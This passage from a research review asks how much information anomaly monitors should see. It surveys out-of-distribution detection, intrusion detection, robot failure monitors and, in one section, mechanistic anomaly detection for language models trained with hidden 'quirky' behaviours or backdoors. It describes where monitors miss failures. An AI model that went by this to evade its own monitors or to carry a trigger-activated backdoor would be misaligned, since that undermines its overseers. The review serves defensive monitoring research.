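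They attribute the oracle's errors to *indistinguishable* features. The difference between the two Mahalanobis detectors measures the harm from *irrelevant* features. Neither the oracle nor the improved detector could be used in practice, because both need examples of the novelty in advance.

Keeping only the relevant directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. In two of the four classifiers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary detector and the oracle. These gains fit the arithmetic in the previous section. Indistinguishable features remained a problem even in the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC for that network was more than 5 points short of perfect.

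The relevant directions also differed between kinds of novelty. In one classifier, the 32 directions best for finding ImageNet-OOD objects made the detector worse at finding textures and nature photographs. A designer therefore can't select the directions once and keep them, which is the problem Zimek and colleagues raised.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible" for any method that reads the features, which seems too strong. Their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features of one layer, and a more flexible method, or one with access to earlier layers, might separate more of the images. The 10-point gain came from knowing the novelty beforehand, so a designer who has to guess would gain less.

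They also tested several popular alternatives. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence in its answer missed about two thirds of novel images at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over 14 models and the three sets. Giving the classifier an extra "none of these" class worked only for novelties that resembled the examples used to train that class. For instance, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "none of these" examples, could recognize that bottles and cans belonged in that class but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Training a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of outside images improved detection in most tests, but it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or slightly different photographs.

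This paper finds that a classifier's features omit too much, but Li and colleagues still want a detector to work from a coarse description of the input that contains what is needed to recognize the novelty and "ideally nothing more". They imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that tracks individual breeds will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. A model that uses only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other species.

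Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a different set of signals. The detector switched off parts of a network in 25 different ways and recorded how its features moved, which gave 77 numbers for each input. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labeled examples of the novelty could detect it from these numbers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector without such examples did as well. These extra measurements of the same network were also no real improvement on its ordinary features. When the novel class was office memos among other documents, they gave an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.937 for the Mahalanobis distance on the features.

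The same study also shows how a mistake in the training data can look like a detector failure. The detector's AUROC on memos was originally 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the network's training data included memos and the detector correctly treated them as normal. Removing them and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. This mistake doesn't seem to be widespread. A test for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and Balachandran attributes that one to the difficulty of the task itself.

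### Supplying what the classifier lacks

If a classifier's features leave out information a monitor needs, the monitor could get it from another source. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers whose training images are all of one kind, such as microscope images of colon tissue. The traits that mark an image as a microscope image are the same throughout the training data, so they can't help the classifier tell one tissue from another. The researchers prove that if a network keeps only what it needs to predict the class, its features contain no information about the kind of image.

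The proof assumes complete compression, which real networks don't achieve. In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues looked at the part of the feature space that plays little role in telling the classes apart. Six of their eight datasets showed severe compression, but in 28 of 30 trials, novel images still had more activity in that part than ordinary images did. Traces of the missing information had evidently survived, but were too faint for standard distance measures to detect.

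The 2025 experiments used 11 image collections, including satellite images, diseased leaves and playing cards. For each collection, a classifier learned about two thirds of the classes, and detectors were tested on two types of new image. Some came from the held-out classes, such as forests for a classifier that had seen only residential and industrial land. Others were of a completely different kind, such as handwritten digits. The experiments also used DINOv2 for comparison, a general image network trained on very varied pictures and not retrained for the task.

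The table shows results, averaged over ten of the collections, for detectors that measure the distance from a new image to the most similar training images. Each figure is the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the novel images, so lower is better.

| Features the detector reads | Held-out classes | Different kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 64.4% | 25.8% |
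| The general network's | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| The general network's first, then the classifier's | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The general network was almost perfect at recognizing a different kind of image, but worse than the classifier at recognizing a new class of the same kind. Using the general network as a filter, then having the other detector check the images that passed, kept most of the advantages of both. Yang and colleagues expected that averaging the two scores would have worked less well, because each detector would have reduced performance on the task the other was good at.

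The filter did badly on the eleventh collection, photographs of rocks, because the training images included oddities such as a picture of a marble countertop. The threshold was set to accept 99% of the training images, and these oddities pushed it so high that the false positive rate for other kinds of image was still 52.5%. Accepting only 98% of the training images cut this rate to 27.9%.

In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues used the general network only during training, so the finished classifier needs no extra compute to run. They took the network's features for each training image and removed the directions that separate the classes. They then trained the classifier to predict what was left of the features as well as the correct label. This is more targeted than van Amersfoort and colleagues' penalty because it specifies which parts of the input the classifier should stay sensitive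 to.

The false positive rate of a Mahalanobis detector, averaged over eight collections, fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for different kinds of image and from 70.1% to 59.1% for held-out classes. The classifier's accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, though it dropped by 4.1 points on a small collection of yoga poses. A classifier can therefore keep information that is irrelevant to its task without getting much worse at it. But a monitor that flags 59% of ordinary images is useless in practice, and Yang and colleagues describe detecting new classes within a familiar kind of image as "largely unsolved".

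These experiments are good evidence that a second source of information can fill a gap in the policy's features, but weaker evidence for collecting every available signal. The general network was a well-chosen second source because it had already learned many of the ways pictures differ. None of the experiments tested adding many arbitrary measurements.

### Unusual processing in language models

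*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies the same idea to how a model arrives at its answer. A detector learns from a set of trusted examples and is meant to flag cases in which the model's internal processing is unusual, even if the answer looks fine and nobody understands the processing in detail.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice or a similar name, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with Bob or a similar name. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

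The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions, with names that hadn't appeared in training. The test was deliberately difficult. In an earlier version, every normal question carried the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any question without that name. Adding more names lowered the scores on most subjects, often by a lot, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on the missing name.

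Johnston and colleagues gave the detectors several kinds of signal:

- **Activations**, either directly or after another network had broken them down into simpler components.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if someone altered each of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words.
- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how much the same kind of alteration would disrupt a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
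- **Other tests**, such as rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed, or using a classifier that had learned to tell common misconceptions from true statements.

They scored most of these with the Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, the comparison of local densities that Zimek and colleagues used in their simulation.

On arithmetic, the best detector for each type of problem had an AUROC between 0.976 and 1.000 in both models. Results on other subjects were much less consistent. The best score on city populations was 0.987 for Mistral but 0.581 for Llama. Llama's scores were also close to chance on three other subjects, but on those it hadn't properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently, so there was little to detect. That doesn't explain its low score on populations, or on sentiment, where its best score was 0.741. Averaged over all subjects,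 the best combination of signal and scoring rule reached about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detection by rephrasing the question was no better than guessing.

Which signal worked best depended on the task. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a detector that read activations scored 0.513, while one that applied the same scoring rule to attribution scored 0.957. On sentiment, activations scored 0.658 and attribution 0.432. This seems a strong reason to use both, since an operator would have had to know the task in advance to choose the better one. Simply joining the two sets of numbers didn't improve performance, but a better way of combining them might, because the two detectors' scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.60. Two detectors that read activations in quite different ways had a correlation of 0.99, so running both of those would add very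 little.

An AUROC of 0.85 here measures how well the detector picked out questions with a Bob-like name, not how well it found wrong answers. The experiment counted an alarm as correct whenever the question had such a name, even though Bob's rule of thumb is sometimes right. The activation detector for Mistral did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.841) than on those where they would differ (0.807), so it was detecting the model's mode, or perhaps still something about the names. The experiment also can't show whether such detectors miss information that the model has discarded, because the model needs the name to determine how to answer and is therefore unlikely to discard it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful as a weak detector where little is at stake, and that their artificial tasks are a poor guide to how well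 it would work elsewhere.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) have since reported much better results with a different signal. They make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of reading its activations. For each change, they record how strongly the altered model still supports its original answer and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. The two should rise and fall together if the answer depends on the same internal processing as the trusted examples, and should be less correlated if it depends on something else.

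They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, even when the model's activations had been disguised to look normal. On image classifiers, it scored 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defenses, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave the model's normal behavior intact, so it must rely on weights that normal behavior hardly uses, and small changes to those weights then disturb the backdoor but not the trusted examples.

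That argument may not carry over to a model that makes an honest mistake using its normal processing, and the evidence on anomalies other than backdoors is still preliminary. The scores can't be compared with those for the quirky models because the tasks are different. The method also has to run the model again for each change to the weights, which would take a lot of computation for a monitor that checks every action.

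## Experiments on alarms about harmless changes

Most of the image experiments so far counted an alarm as correct whenever the image came from outside the training data, even if the change was harmless. Other experiments measured how often detectors flag harmless changes and miss dangerous cases that look ordinary. These experiments are the main empirical evidence against showing a monitor everything, although several also contain evidence for it.

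### Benchmarks that rewarded the wrong thing

From about 2017, the standard way to test an OOD detector was to train a classifier on one collection of images and check whether the detector could tell those images from ones in a different collection. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, objected that two collections also differ in ways unrelated to their subjects, such as the camera and the image compression. They argued that a useful detector should tolerate these differences and flag new kinds of object.

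To show how easy the benchmarks were, they built a deliberately crude detector that modeled only the pixel values in each color channel, not shapes or objects. They scored it by average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over many thresholds. Random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test. The crude detector scored between 97% and nearly 100% on four of five standard tests. It scored 58% on the fifth, but measuring how much edge each picture contained raised that to about 87.5%.

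Ahmed and Courville then trained classifiers on nine of the ten classes in a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested how well detectors could find the tenth. The crude detector's average precision fell to 11%, when guessing would give about 10%. A detector that used the classifier's confidence scored 35%. Training the classifier to also recognize how a picture had been rotated raised this to 40% and slightly improved its accuracy on the nine classes. The improvement came from making the classifier learn more about each picture than its labels required, so the paper does not argue for seeing as little as possible.

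Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the task. In their example, a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but not for one that recognizes furniture. Researchers have since largely adopted this view. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines the task as finding inputs from categories outside the training set. It treats detecting wrong answers about familiar categories as a separate problem.

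### Novelty and errors

Guérin and colleagues think the separate problem of detecting the classifier's errors is the one that matters. Their standard can conflict with Ahmed and Courville's. If a new camera causes a classifier to make mistakes, a good error monitor raises an alarm, but a detector designed to ignore camera differences does not.

The experiments compared the two standards using three image collections and two neural networks. They used nine sets of unusual images for each collection. Three contained new classes, three contained ordinary images made brighter, blurrier or more pixelated, and three contained images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. This gave 54 combinations of network and test.

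They first calculated how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch, using their knowledge of where every image came from. Median recall was below 93% even for new classes, which should be the easiest case because the classifier is wrong about every unusual image. The detector missed the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. Recall was worse for the other two types of unusual image, and many alarms were false because the classifier's answer was still right.

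The 93% figure probably overstates how well novelty detection works, because unusual images were so common in the tests. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary images and every novel one. If half of all images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the classifier's errors. If one in a hundred is novel, it catches only about 14%, because most of the errors involve ordinary images.

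Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Some of the rankings changed when they scored the monitors on errors instead of novelty. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it did not stand out in the same way on novelty. A designer who relied on published novelty scores could therefore choose the wrong monitor. (For monitors that needed a threshold, the experimenters picked the best one with the answers in hand, so the scores themselves are optimistic.)

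They also found that monitors work better when they learn only from images the classifier got right. Monitors usually learn what is normal from the whole training set, including images the classifier got wrong. One of the classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images raised Outside-the-Box's average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 combinations.

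### How a familiar background hides a new object

An irrelevant signal can also make a new object look normal. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each kind of bird appeared in its usual habitat. They then showed the classifiers pictures of land and water without birds, and unrelated pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes. The table gives the share of these pictures missed by a detector that reads the classifier's output, at a false positive rate of 5%.

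| Training birds in their usual habitat | Missed: habitat without a bird | Missed: unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird. As the correlation grew, detection got worse for both kinds of picture. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for the empty habitats, so the rise from 60% to 74% isn't conclusive. The increase for unrelated pictures was larger and appeared in all three collections of them.

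The classifiers' answers suggest why this happened. On average, they labeled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. The same thing happened when Ming and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize gray hair using face photographs in which 83% of the gray-haired people were men and 83% of the others were women. It classified 86.5% of bald men as gray-haired, and the detector missed 71% of them.

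They also proved that this can happen even if a classifier seems reliable in every setting it was trained on. Their model divides a picture into essential features, such as the shape of a beak, and features of the surroundings, such as water.

1. The surroundings differ between training settings. But if there are no more settings than features of the surroundings, and the settings differ in sufficiently independent ways, some combination $b$ of those features predicts the label equally well in all of them.
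2. A classifier that uses $b$ makes fewer errors than one that uses only essential features, and testing it across the training settings reveals nothing wrong.
3. Now the classifier meets a new object whose essential features favor neither class. If the two classes are equally common, its confidence that the object belongs to the first class is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta b}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how strongly $b$ predicts the label. The object itself has dropped out of the formula. With the right background, the classifier can be 99% confident about something that is not a bird at all, and a detector that looks for low confidence will miss it.

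The theorem shows that such objects exist, but not that they are common. It is also about confidence, and detectors that read the classifier's features may do better. When 70% of the birds were in their usual habitat, a Mahalanobis detector that read features missed under 1% of unrelated pictures, compared with 48% for a detector that read confidence. On empty habitats, the feature detector still missed 69%, compared with 75% for the confidence detector.

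### Detectors trained without labels

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) shows that the training method limits what a detector learns even when it is trained without labels. A designer who wants a detector to notice everything might leave out labels so that no list of categories restricts it. The detector then learns from an artificial exercise instead, such as matching two altered copies of the same picture or working out how far a picture is rotated, and the network tends to keep whatever information the exercise requires.

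Suppose a picture of a face contains two independent kinds of information, the person's identity and their expression, and the exercise can be solved from identity alone. Yang and colleagues prove that if a network keeps only the information it needs for the exercise, its features will contain nothing about expression, so no detector that reads them can recognize a new expression. Training the network only on pictures with certain expressions doesn't help, because that choice reveals nothing about identity. They call this *label blindness*. Yang, Kar and colleagues found the reverse problem, where training on labels removed information about the kind of image. This proof, too, assumes complete compression.

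To test this, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes from collections of facial expressions, car models and foods. The new images therefore resembled the familiar ones in almost everything except class. The table shows the best AUROC in each group.

| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
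| Best of six trained without labels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Best of three using a model trained on captioned images | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The detectors without labels performed close to chance on expressions and cars, although they had access to every pixel. The captioned images, which came from outside the task, helped the third group only where the captions were relevant to the distinction the detector had to make. Many captions named the make and model of a car, for example, whereas the word "angry" could accompany a picture of a fist.

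Detectors without labels can still work well when new images look very different from the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues would also accept them where new categories are very unlikely, as in a collection of Second World War aircraft, since nobody will add new types.

### Irrelevant columns in a table

The records an operator collects from a computer system look more like tables of numbers than photographs. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 anomaly detection algorithms on 57 tabular datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and security. In one experiment they added columns of random numbers, up to half as many as the table originally had.

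AUROC fell by up to 10% for algorithms trained on unlabeled or partly labeled data, and by no more than 5% for those trained on fully labeled data. The theory predicts this difference. Han and colleagues attribute it to the labels, which let an algorithm learn which columns to ignore. Some methods based on decision trees do this automatically.

A loss of 10% is small compared with the worked example, in which 99 useless signals cut recall from 92% to 11.5%. But at most a third of the columns in these tables were useless, and the added noise was unrelated to anything else. Real logs may be harder to monitor, because an irrelevant column can drift over time or change with every software update.

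Knowing something about the anomalies made a larger difference. With labels for 1% of them, most algorithms designed for partly labeled data did better than the best algorithm without labels. Han and colleagues also created datasets with only one type of anomaly each. As in the theoretical examples, a good guess about the type of failure helped a lot. For three of the four types, a method that used no labels but suited that type beat most methods that had some labels. The method that was best at finding points unlike their immediate neighbors did poorly when the anomalies formed a cluster of their own.

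### Robot monitors that respond to performance

A needless alarm may stop a robot or call a person over to take control. *EqC* (2026), which describes a method for robots that keep learning, points out that robots also often fail in familiar scenes, because an object slips or something blocks the camera.

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues built a monitor that measures how well the policy performs and ignores how the surroundings look. Each attempt at a task gets a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

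1. During training, they calculate an upper bound $\bar{C}$ on the policy's average cost in conditions like those it trained on. The bound holds with high confidence.
2. They run the policy in $n$ new environments and record its average cost $\hat{C}$.
3. If $\hat{C}$ is above $\bar{C}$, the probability of doing at least this badly in conditions no worse than those in training is at most

$$e^{-2n(\hat{C}-\bar{C})^2}.$$

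The monitor raises an alarm when this falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, the bound was 0.10, with each failed attempt counted as 1. Three failures in four attempts would give $e^{-2 \times 4 \times 0.65^2} \approx 0.034$, which is low enough for an alarm. When the experimenters replaced the mugs with bowls, the monitor raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and after three with a real arm.

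They also tested the monitor on a drone that uses depth images to avoid obstacles. In one simulation, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that hardly affected the drone's performance. Two standard OOD detectors that read the policy's outputs raised alarms on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the new monitor raised them on 0.1%. The standard detectors even raised alarms when the obstacles had become easier to avoid.

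This is strong evidence against alarms based on novelty alone, but another test on the same drone supports giving a monitor information that the policy lacks. The experimenters used a fan to create wind, which doesn't show up in a depth image. A detector that reads only the policy's outputs couldn't have picked it up. The new monitor detected the strongest wind, about 5 meters per second, using just one extra signal, a measurement of how close the drone came to the obstacles.

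The method's main drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before the monitor can react. The monitor can also need a lot of evidence. After the real drone flew ten times through narrower gaps, the monitor was only 81% confident that conditions had become worse, which was too low for an alarm. Farid and colleagues suggest that a future version could use predicted costs.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried to warn of failures in advance by combining two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the policy's view of the scene is, and the second is how uncertain the policy is about what to do, measured by sampling many possible actions and checking how widely they spread. The system learns what is normal from 10 to 50 successful runs and needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over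 a short period.

They compared this with a rule that raises an alarm if either signal is high. The table shows averages over five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, with many runs in deliberately altered conditions.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Loose | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal high | Loose | 100% | 95% |
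| Both signals high | Strict | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal high | Strict | 93% | 57% |

At the same threshold, requiring both signals always reduces false alarms and risks missing failures. Comparing the first and last rows is more informative because they have similar recall. Between those rows, requiring both signals cut the false positive rate from 57% to 35%, which would still be too high for most routine work. The "either" rule gave earlier warnings, after 20% of the maximum running time on average instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues think a more sensitive rule may be preferable where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

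Adding a second signal therefore reduced false alarms under one rule and increased them under the other. Requiring both signals to agree makes sense only if they respond to the same failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that uses one detector for erratic movements and a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. A robot that steadily repeats a useless action would set off only the second. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does, which the work acknowledges could increase false alarms.

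An early alarm may be a false one. On two groups of simulated tasks in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that read the robot policy's dense activations raised alarms sooner than one that used a set of named features. But 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the simulator registered the start of a failure, compared with 7% to 21% for the other monitor. Some of these early alarms may have correctly predicted a failure, and others may have been false alarms in runs that happened to fail later.

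### When nobody knows yet whether a change is harmless

People who favor watching more signals can point out that the researchers in all these experiments judged afterward which alarms were justified. Guérin and colleagues had the correct label for every image, and Römer and colleagues knew how each run had ended. An operator has to respond to an alarm without knowing the correct label or how the run will end.

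The same change can also be harmless when small and serious when large, as with the brightened photographs described earlier. A monitor that learned to ignore brightness because a slight increase did little damage would give no warning when a larger increase made the classifier unreliable. But *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot policy, cites evidence that even small changes in how a camera forms an image can expose weaknesses in a network's visual features.

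The bird experiments may be the best argument for letting a monitor see more than the system needs to see. Telling waterbirds from landbirds doesn't require the background, but a classifier trained mostly on ducks in water comes to rely on the water. An unusual background is then a good reason to expect a mistake, and a monitor that tracked backgrounds could give a warning. Whether a signal is relevant therefore depends on what the policy has learned as well as on the task, and retraining the policy can change it.

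Farid and colleagues' monitor avoids the need to guess, because it responds to poor performance whatever the cause. That is good enough if the first few failures do little harm, as when a factory's robot arm drops three bowls before its operators learn that it can't handle them. But if the policy is an agent with permission to delete a company's databases, its operators need a warning before the first failure, and they may have to accept some alarms about harmless changes to get it.

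## Experiments on how much data an intrusion detector needs

A company guarding its network also needs a warning before the first serious failure, and security researchers have tested many kinds of data for giving one. Some of their experiments keep the attacks the same and change only the signals, so they are more direct evidence about what a monitor should see than most of the image experiments. They also cover machine logs like those that could help a monitor watch a coding agent. Their main weakness is that researchers staged most of the attacks and much of the harmless activity.

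### What an intrusion detector can watch

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, describe the usual division between network-based detectors, which inspect traffic as it passes some point in a network, and host-based detectors, which run on a single machine. Between them, these detectors can use three main kinds of data:

- **Packet contents.** Computers exchange data in small packets. Their full contents are the most detailed record of the traffic, but they take up a lot of space and are often encrypted.
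- **Connection summaries.** A *flow* is the series of packets that share the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same protocol. A summary gives its duration, the number of bytes sent each way and similar facts. Cisco developed the most common format, NetFlow, in 1996, and *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) notes that most routers and switches can produce it. Researchers often use a free tool, CICFlowMeter, that calculates about 80 statistics for each connection.
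- **Program activity.** These records come from machine logs like the ones around the coding agent described earlier. Researchers often join them into a *provenance graph*, in which programs, files and connections are points and the actions between them are lines.

Network data is useful for detecting attacks that flood a target with traffic from many machines, because no single machine's logs show the whole attack. But a program that alters a file on its own machine may produce no network traffic. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) made the ambitious claim that provenance, the third kind of data, is ideal for intrusion detection because it covers everything a system does, regardless of how the attacker got in. It also called graph analysis "the ultimate means towards achieving complete security coverage".

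Few experiments can test that claim against network data. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) points out that few public datasets contain both network and host records. Most studies therefore compare larger and smaller sets of the same kind of data. In this field, a *feature* is one measurement, such as a connection's duration, not an activation inside a neural network.

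### Short and long descriptions of the same traffic

*Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) started with packet recordings from four test networks on which researchers had generated ordinary traffic and staged attacks. Each dataset's creators had chosen their own set of 42 to 75 features, and only three features appeared in all four datasets.

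Sarhan and colleagues reprocessed the recordings, describing each connection first with 12 NetFlow features and then with 43. For each version of each dataset, they used 70% of the labeled connections to train a classifier that combines many decision trees, and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate.

| Dataset | Connections (original / 43-feature version) | 12 features | 43 features | Original features |
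|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 2.5 / 2.4 million | 90.7% / 1.01% | 97.1% / 0.16% | 49: 91.3% / 0.35% |
| BoT-IoT | 3.7 / 37.8 million | 93.7% / 1.13% | 100% / 0.26% | 42: 100% / 1.05% |
| ToN-IoT | 22.3 / 16.9 million | 99.7% / 0.37% | 99.8% / 0.58% | 44: 97.9% / 2.10% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 16.2 / 18.9 million | 94.7% / 4.59% | 96.9% / 0.31% | 75: 94.8% / 1.07% |

Using 43 features instead of 12 raised recall in every dataset and reduced false alarms in all but ToN-IoT. The difference in false alarms matters most for CSE-CIC-IDS2018. If one connection in a thousand were an attack, about 2% of alarms would be real with 12 features, 24% with 43, and 8% with the dataset's original 75.

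The 43 features did better than the 75. They are a different description of the same traffic, not a selection from the 75, so Blackwell's theorem, which implies that an ideal monitor never does worse with more signals, doesn't predict which set should do better. Going from 12 features to 43 is closer to a test of adding signals, because the longer list includes the shorter one, and the extra signals mostly helped.

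The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Versions of the same dataset often contain different numbers of connections, and in ToN-IoT, attacks make up 96% of the original version but 64% of the 43-feature one. The original BoT-IoT has only 477 harmless connections, so a false positive rate of 1.05% means about five mistakes. With so few harmless connections, the original can't be compared precisely with the 43-feature version.

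The longer list helped more when the classifier also had to name the type of attack. With 12 features on ToN-IoT, it could tell attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly but identified the right category for only 56% of connections. With 43 features it managed 98%. For scanning, in which an attacker probes a network for weaknesses, the share rose from 31% to nearly 100%. An operator who only wants an alarm might therefore be content with the short list, while one who has to decide how to respond would not. (A few categories went the other way. The classifier recognized 53% of attacks that secretly relay traffic between two machines with 12 features and 37% with 43.)

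In a second paper, *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (2021), Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann compared the 43 NetFlow features with CICFlowMeter's larger set, which had 83 features in two datasets and 75 in the third. They tested each set with a *random forest*, another combination of decision trees, and a small neural network. The smaller set usually did as well or better. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the neural network had higher recall with the smaller set (94.7% versus 85.7%) and a lower false positive rate. The exception was the neural network on ToN-IoT, where the smaller set raised recall from 92.3% to 95.3% but also raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.1%.

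The most influential features differed between datasets, and even between classifiers on the same dataset. In the larger description of ToN-IoT, measures of how long a connection sat idle accounted for more than half of the influence on the random forest's answers but had little influence on the neural network's. Sarhan and colleagues concluded that no single selection of the most important features was best for all the datasets.

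### Keeping only the most useful features

Feature selection ranks the available features and discards the lowest-ranked ones. Recent studies suggest that a classifier trained on labeled attacks can lose most of its features without performing noticeably worse.

*Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) added features one at a time, starting with the most useful. It scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which reflects both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The score was 0.9744 with 15 features and 0.9747 with all 38. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Classifiers for Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy was 99.1% with either 20 or all 38 features, and 98.9% with ten. *AFI-ID*, which describes another selection method, reports 93.54% accuracy with either 21 or 27 of the original 80 features.

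These results are good evidence that a small set of features can be enough to detect known attacks, which would save storage and computing time. The full sets scored just as well or very slightly better, so the results aren't evidence that the discarded features did any harm. *BARS* (2026) argues that features that don't help separate out attacks can still cause false alarms. The statistical theory and the *ADBench* experiments suggest that this is mainly a danger for detectors trained without labeled attacks.

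The choice of score also affects which features a designer keeps. *nCMD* (2026) compared methods for choosing just five features from a dataset of mostly harmless traffic. One method reached 93.9% accuracy, but its average score across the types of traffic was only 0.39 out of 1 because it did badly on the rarer attacks. Another had 91.5% accuracy but a higher average score of 0.46. A designer who selected features by overall accuracy would have picked the first method and lost some ability to recognize rare attacks, which may be the important ones.

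New attacks are a harder problem, because a ranking based on known attacks can't show which features a new one will affect. *Adaptive class-aware feature selection for high-dimensional and imbalanced multi-class network intrusion detection* reports that 65 of the 74 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had a statistically significant connection to the type of traffic, but its method kept only 22. Many of the others presumably repeated information that the 22 already supplied, but they might add information about a different attack.

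Automatic selection can also pick features that are useful only in the laboratory. In *SDNGuardStack* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with the type of attack was the flow's identification label, and the sender's address ranked third. Staged attacks often all come from a few known machines, so a detector can succeed by learning their addresses, but this would not help it detect an intruder who connects from somewhere else.

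Sarhan and colleagues removed addresses, ports and timestamps before training for this reason. In UNSW-NB15 they also had to remove "time to live", a counter in each packet that falls by one each time a router forwards it. The counter correlated so strongly with the labels that a classifier could have relied on it almost alone, but it probably reflected where the attacking machines were in the test network rather than anything about their attacks.

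### Simpler detectors of program activity

Detectors that read provenance graphs normally learn only from harmless activity, so they are closer to the anomaly detectors of the theory section. Many use a *graph neural network*, which evaluates each program partly by combining information about the files, connections and other programs around it. This gives a detector a lot of context, but until recently few researchers had checked whether detectors need it.

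Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in one shared framework and removed or recombined their parts. They tested them on recordings of staged intrusions that DARPA, a US defense research agency, had sponsored. The experiments took 453 days of computing time. The simplest successful design, which they named Velox, works as follows:

1. It takes one event at a time, such as a program reading a file.
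2. It converts the text that describes the two things involved into numbers. For a program this is its command line, for a file its path, and for a connection its address.
3. A small neural network uses those numbers to predict what kind of event it was, such as a read or a write.
4. If the prediction is poor, the event is unusual for that pair, and Velox flags the program, file or connection involved.

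Velox leaves out the graph neural network and any record of earlier or neighboring events, but it matched or exceeded the best existing detectors on five of seven datasets while using less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) write in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that they hadn't expected the text alone to detect such attacks so well.

In this experiment, information about an event's surroundings added little once the detector had the names of the things involved. The result is only limited support for a minimal-information monitor. Velox needs less context for each decision, but someone still has to record every event, along with the file paths and command lines, and much of the saving comes from a simpler calculation.

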